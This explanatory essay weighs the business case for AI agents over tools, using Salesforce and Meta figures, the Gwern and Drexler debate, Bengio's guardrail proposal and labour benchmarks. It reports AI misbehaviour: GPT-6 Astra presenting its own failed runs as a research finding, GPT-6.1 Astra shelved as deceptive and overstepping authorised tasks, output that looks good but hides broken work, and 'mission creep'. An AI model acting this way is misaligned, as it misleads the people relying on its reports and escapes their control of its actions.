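Salesforce's *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF* reports ARR of $800 million and 29,000 deals by the end of January 2026. Management said the deals came from some 22,000 to 23,000 customers, according to the earnings call summary in StatementDog's *賽富時 (CRM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Salesforce (2026) reported ARR of $1.2 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

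The second-quarter figure was above $1.5 billion, but Salesforce (2026) widened the definition that quarter. It added Slackbot, an assistant inside its messaging program Slack, and Headless 360, which lets outside agents use Salesforce without its user interface. The rise from $1.2 billion therefore overstates how fast the original product grew.

| Quarter ending | Agentforce ARR | Growth in a year | Agentic Work Units in the quarter |
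|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $540 million | 330% | not published |
| January 2026 | $800 million | 169% | about 0.77 billion |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | 205% | about 1.6 billion (implied by the next quarter's growth) |
| July 2026 | over $1.5 billion (wider definition) | over 240% | 3.2 billion, later restated as 4 billion |
| October 2026 | not published | not published | 7.2 billion |

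This would be a very good first two years for most software companies, but Agentforce is a small part of Salesforce, which expects full-year revenue of $46.25 billion to $46.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Agentforce's last published ARR is a little over 3 per cent of that. At that rate it brought in about $375 million a quarter, less than the $456 million from Informatica, a data management company Salesforce had bought.

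Agentforce looks better as a source of growth. Its ARR rose by about $1 billion between October 2025 and July 2026, while Salesforce expects total revenue to rise by nearly $5 billion over the fiscal year. Customers were less sure of the benefit. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* described a report in which customers doubted their data was ready for agents.

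Salesforce also agreed to buy two companies that automate customer service. In June 2026 Salesforce (2026) announced that it would pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose customer service agent it credited with "industry-leading resolution rates". In November it agreed to buy Cresta for $2.7 billion. Together, the prices are about four times Agentforce's last published ARR. Benioff had claimed the clearest lead in customer service in 2024, when he said that only Salesforce was delivering autonomous agents at scale.

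### Work units in place of dollars

Salesforce had published a separate revenue figure for Agentforce for four quarters, but its results of 2 December 2026 omitted it. The company instead reported 7.2 billion Agentic Work Units for the quarter. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, credited the news site Semafor with noticing the omission.

A work unit is a task that an AI agent has completed in Agentforce or Slack. Salesforce introduced the measure in February 2026, when Benioff described the units as moments when AI "wasn't just reasoning" but delivering real work. Management argued that tokens show only how much text a model has processed, and a model can process a lot of text without finishing a task. That is a fair objection to counting tokens, but a count of tasks doesn't show how hard they were, whether a person had to redo them, or what anyone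 paid. *Salesforce Posts $11.2bn Quarter but Investors Fret Over AI Transition* (2026) reports that independent analysts questioned what the unit measures as soon as it appeared.

The company's own totals suggest the unit is small. By April 2026 it had processed 28.6 trillion tokens and delivered 3.8 billion units, or about 7,500 tokens per unit. That is enough for a few calls to a model, perhaps to look up an order and write a reply, but far less than an employee does in a day.

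Rough revenue per unit is more revealing. In the quarter to April, ARR of $1.2 billion meant about $300 million of revenue, or 18 cents a unit. In the next quarter, revenue of $375 million and 3.2 billion units meant 12 cents a unit, even though the wider definition had added revenue. The number of tasks was rising much faster than revenue. Salesforce then restated the quarter's 3.2 billion units as 4 billion, which made growth in the following quarter look slower.

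Salesforce gave no detailed reason for dropping the revenue figure. One possible reason is bundling, because a company that includes agents in the price of a seat has to decide how much of that price to count as agent revenue. Salesforce (2026) had regrouped its revenue categories for fiscal 2027 because, it said, Agentforce was embedded in every application. Yet it still published the separate figure in May and August of that fiscal year. ARR may well have kept rising in the autumn, but investors can no longer tell whether customers are paying much more for digital labor or only using more of what their seats include.

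Salesforce also took "Agentforce" out of the names of its top products a week before its annual conference in September 2026, according to *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026), and Sales Cloud got its old name back. With its December results, Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, which lets ChatGPT and OpenAI's personal agents work with a company's Salesforce records. Similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude already existed. In each case another company supplies the AI worker, and Salesforce supplies the records, permissions and rules. This is a sensible business, and quite close to the one Nadella had predicted for application makers.

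### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg made his forecast three times in January 2025, each time more cautiously. On the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* on 10 January, he said that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer". He said it would be expensive to run at first, but that AI engineers would eventually write much of the code in Meta's apps. In a Facebook post on 24 January, he wrote that Meta would build an AI engineer that would "start contributing increasing amounts of code" to its research and development. On Meta's earnings call on 29 January, he said he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the abilities of a good mid-level engineer.

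The differences matter for judging the forecast. A company can have an agent that contributes code but couldn't hold an engineer's job, and something may become possible to build in a given year without anyone building it that year.

Zuckerberg told investors that such an agent could become a very large market over time, but his first reason for wanting one was to help Meta's own AI research, where the first company to build one would have an advantage. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta wanted coding and research agents that fitted its own systems and improved Llama, the AI models it was then building, rather than a general tool for developers. He guessed that AI would write most of the code for that work within 12 to 18 months.

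Zuckerberg therefore had to persuade shareholders but not customers. His January post also announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, and a year later Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026. Much of the computing capacity also serves advertising and Meta's other products. Salesforce expected its capital spending to be about 1.5 per cent of revenue, or some $700 million, so Meta's upper figure was nearly 200 times as large. Spending on that scale is good evidence that Zuckerberg believed what he said about AI, but it also gave him a strong reason to keep saying it.

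### What 30 per cent more output means

In January 2026, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30 per cent since the start of 2025. She said most of the gain came from coding agents. Output among the heaviest users of AI coding tools had risen 80 per cent in a year.

This is evidence that agents help engineers, but it does not show that an agent can replace one. Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours, four of them writing code and six deciding what to build, reviewing changes, talking to other teams and dealing with faults. If an agent cuts the writing from 4 hours to 1.7, the job takes 7.7 hours and output rises by 30 per cent. Even an agent that wrote the code instantly would raise output by only 67 per cent, because the other six hours of work would remain. Without the engineer, nobody would do that work and the job would not get finished.

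A gain of 80 per cent would cut the job to slightly less than 5.6 hours in total, so agents would have to be taking over some of the deciding and reviewing too. But the heaviest users may already have been unusually good engineers, or may have had work that suits agents. The gain also depends on how Meta measures output. If it counts finished code changes, agents can raise the number by leading engineers to make more and smaller changes.

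A company can still use a gain in output to employ fewer people. Ten engineers who each produce 30 per cent more do the work of thirteen, so a manager who needs only the original output can employ eight. In December 2024, for example, Benioff said that his head of engineering had asked for no new engineers because the existing 13,000 were over 30 per cent more productive. At both Salesforce and Meta, the remaining engineers direct and check the agents. An agent that took on all of an engineer's duties for months, with no more supervision than the engineer needed, would be evidence of replacement.

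Zuckerberg's forecast was roughly right about coding and wrong about who would lead. By late 2026 the strongest models could often do a day's worth of programming, but Claude Code, the breakthrough Sequoia described, came from Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, Zuckerberg admitted to his staff that progress on agents had not sped up as he expected.

### From engineers to personal agents

In July 2026 Zuckerberg made a different forecast, that billions of people would have personal agents. On 21 October he said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

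That is a fast start, though it is under 3 per cent of the two countries' population, and the number of accounts doesn't show how many people gave Muse a second task. The figure is also for a different product. Someone who uses Muse to book a table is usually not replacing a worker, so even a billion users would not confirm the forecast about engineers.

With Muse, Zuckerberg is closer to Benioff's position, because both now need people outside their companies to adopt agents. But Salesforce has to persuade a business that an agent is worth paying for, and the business can compare the price with a wage. Meta can give the public an agent and earn money from advertisers or shops instead. Muse could therefore become very popular without anyone finding out what its work is worth.

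## What the statements show about the incentive to build agents

Writers on AI safety often argue that developers will build agents even where tools would be safer, because agents make more money. The executives' statements look like good support for that argument, which has four steps:

1. Buyers pay more for finished work than for assistance.
2. Finished work needs a system that acts without a person at each step.
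3. Companies therefore earn more by removing the person.
4. So developers build agents rather than tools.

The incentive to build agents matters to people who worry about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bad advice from a misaligned tool does harm only if someone follows it, while a misaligned agent can move money or delete files before anyone looks. If market pressure removes the person, any safety plan that limits AI to giving advice will be hard to maintain. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are pursuing agents because "it makes business sense". The five speakers made the same kind of business claim, and their forecasts covered sales, costs and staff rather than this risk.

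### Testing the steps

The evidence only partly supports the claim about what buyers pay. In the hypothetical example of a firm with a million support tickets, selling the work nearly tripled the vendor's revenue but hardly changed its gross profit. Salesforce has also moved back towards charging per seat.

Selling finished work does not strictly require removing people either. Accountants and outsourcing firms have always sold it with people doing every step. Removing those people makes the work cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the errors they were catching.

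A ticket at the invented firm costs $6 in wages, or about 12 minutes at $30 an hour. The agent resolves it for $1. If an employee spends three minutes approving each proposal, that adds $1.50, so the firm saves $3.50 a ticket even with a person approving every case. Dropping the approval saves another $1.50, but only makes sense if the employee was preventing less than $1.50 of damage per ticket on average. If a wrong refund costs $100, the break-even point is 1.5 mistakes caught in every 100 tickets. The firm could also have the employee check only the largest refunds. If those are a tenth of all tickets, approval costs an average of 15 cents per ticket.

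The incentive to remove the human reviewer is strong for frequent, cheap and reversible actions and weak for rare, expensive ones. It also grows as models improve, because the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch. Once the reviewer catches only one mistake in 200 tickets, the firm pays $1.50 per ticket to prevent an average of 50 cents of damage.

Developers usually sell one model as both an agent and a tool, though the last step assumes they choose between the two. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model for filling in online forms and updating customer records, and also for drafting summaries that a person can edit. Customers decide how much it can do when they set its permissions. *Aren't AIs just tools?* counters that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so customers who want only a tool may still get a model that behaves like an agent.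 If that is right, commercial pressure matters during training as well as at the sale.

### The older debate

The argument is much older than the speeches. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as a safer design. His example was Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that such tools would lose in competition, first because they would be slower. If a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the algorithm can make the process more than twice as fast. The same arithmetic limited the gains for Meta's engineers. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007,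 Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to think. An agent can also behave as a tool by only communicating, so it should never do worse than one. As he notes, this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. In business, learning that by trial and error could be expensive. He concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

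Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that he expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. Such a service can work without a person at each step and still stop when the job is done. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as assuming that the danger from agents is important, and warns that developers could probably build misaligned agents with the same methods.

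Most of what the executives described would fit Drexler's picture, because resolving a complaint, changing some code and booking a blood test are all bounded jobs. Buhler's economy of lasting agents that trade with one another goes beyond that picture, and a personal agent that runs for years might too. But the sales argument for agents is mainly that they remove a person from a task. That gives much less reason to build systems with long-term goals of their own, which are what worry safety researchers most.

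*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" without goals. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, both with estimates of uncertainty. Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, blocking an agent's next action if the estimated chance of harm was too high. The incentive argument is a serious objection to Scientist AI as a replacement for agents. Scientist AI has better commercial prospects as a guardrail, because companies could sell more agents if customers trusted the guardrail.

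Gwern first published his essay in 2016 and Drexler his report in 2019, so neither built his case on the five speakers. Bengio bases his proposal on the danger from agents, which does not depend on anyone's sales forecast. Another work on AI safety, *AGI isn't just a technology*, takes from Gwern the view that people will not stop short of fully agentic AI. Because these writers have no agent product to sell, their work supports the incentive argument better than the speeches do.

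### What an executive's word is worth

A statement is strong evidence when the speaker would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose that a chief executive would predict a huge market for agents 95 per cent of the time if one were coming, and 85 per cent of the time if it were not, since the prediction helps the share price either way. A listener who had put the chance of such a market at 50 per cent should raise it to about 53 per cent after hearing the prediction. Five independent predictions would raise it to 64 per cent, but these five are not independent, because Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft and Meta, and Sequoia owns part of OpenAI.

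Nadella's admission that Copilot lost ground, and his account of how, is stronger evidence than all five forecasts of trillions. If Anthropic's agent loop did change the coding market, there might be a 30 per cent chance that he would say so, and if it did not, a 3 per cent chance. A listener who started at even odds should then be 91 per cent confident after hearing him say it. All these percentages are invented, but the gap between the two cases is real.

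An executive's statements are evidence of what the company will fund, because the executive has a large say in the budget. That spending is also the best reply to the charge that the speeches were sales talk. Meta's data centres are too large an investment to be made only to support a sales pitch, but they also serve advertising, so they show a belief in AI more than a belief in agents. Salesforce's agreements to buy Fin and Cresta are smaller but more specific to agents, though they show only what Salesforce expects its customers to want.

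The predictions may also help cause the spending they describe. A founder who reads that Sequoia wants autopilots has a reason to pitch one, and a manager who hears that competitors are taking on digital workers has a reason to start a trial. In a 2025 poll by the research firm Gartner, 8 per cent of respondents had invested nothing in agents and 31 per cent were waiting or unsure, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*. The other 61 per cent or so had already invested some money, at a time when Gartner thought most of the products had little value.

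### Cancelled projects and real revenue

Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's June 2025 forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value. The deadline is still a year away. Most of the projects were early experiments, so losing 40 per cent of them would not be a disaster. Gartner also considered models too immature for complex business goals, but it was judging the models of mid-2025, and the best ones have improved a great deal since.

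Gartner also accused vendors of "agent washing", or renaming chatbots and assistants as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were selling real agents. This partly supports the incentive argument, since vendors would not bother with the label unless it attracted buyers or investors. But a vendor who can profit from the label alone has less reason to build a product that works without a person.

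Anthropic's revenue is harder to dismiss as hype. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to its securities filing. It also made an operating loss of $567 million. Claude Code very likely accounts for a good part of the revenue growth, but Anthropic also sells chatbot subscriptions and API access to its models, which customers use to build both tools and agents. The total shows that buyers will pay a lot for AI, but not how much of that they pay for unsupervised work.

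### Agents on paid work

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes closer to measuring finished work. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

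The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic comparisons reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

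That rise could make the work profitable to sell. The average project is worth about $580, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing for each attempt. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable project cost about $950, so a vendor paid only for successes would have lost money. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent and the same budget, the cost falls to about $360. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a cut in the price per token.

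These sums leave out the cost of finding the failures. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. A client relying on the AI judge would have approved nearly three times as many projects as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the accompanying 3D model was malformed, which only someone who opened it would have seen. At this level of reliability, the person who used to do the work still has to check the agent's output.

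The testers also found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some projects that would take a person hours. Sequoia's forecast of agents handling day-long tasks is therefore a poor guide to which jobs outside programming they can take over.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22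 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the newest models, and again none met the standard for employees. The test is somewhat harsher than it looks because it leaves out work that AI already does well. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

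Work that is two-thirds right is useful as a draft but can't be sold as finished. So for jobs like Epoch's, a tool is still the better commercial choice in late 2026, and each job becomes a candidate for an agent when the results no longer need correcting. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in tests like the Remote Labor Index are well defined and self-contained, so even a perfect score would not show that agents could do the work of a whole profession.

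Price also limits which tasks buyers will give to agents. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a test of 206 tasks in fields where they thought the strongest models were most valuable, such as chip design and finance. They left out government and real estate, and said that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

### Reasons to keep the person

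Liability gives companies another reason to keep a person in charge. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot could only give information, and a company whose agent can sign contracts or issue refunds faces greater liability. Vendors can offer to cover the losses, but then they have to charge for that coverage. Harvey avoids the problem by leaving responsibility with the lawyers who use it.

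Developers also sometimes hold back releases. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

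OpenAI gave up some revenue by waiting, so the incentive to ship agents can be resisted. But an agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, since no business can let it handle customer records unsupervised. The decision to wait therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with an agent that was unsafe in ways its customers would not notice.

By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, and he called "mission creep" common. Most of the feedback he collected was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that coming releases would prioritize making the models "nice to work with".
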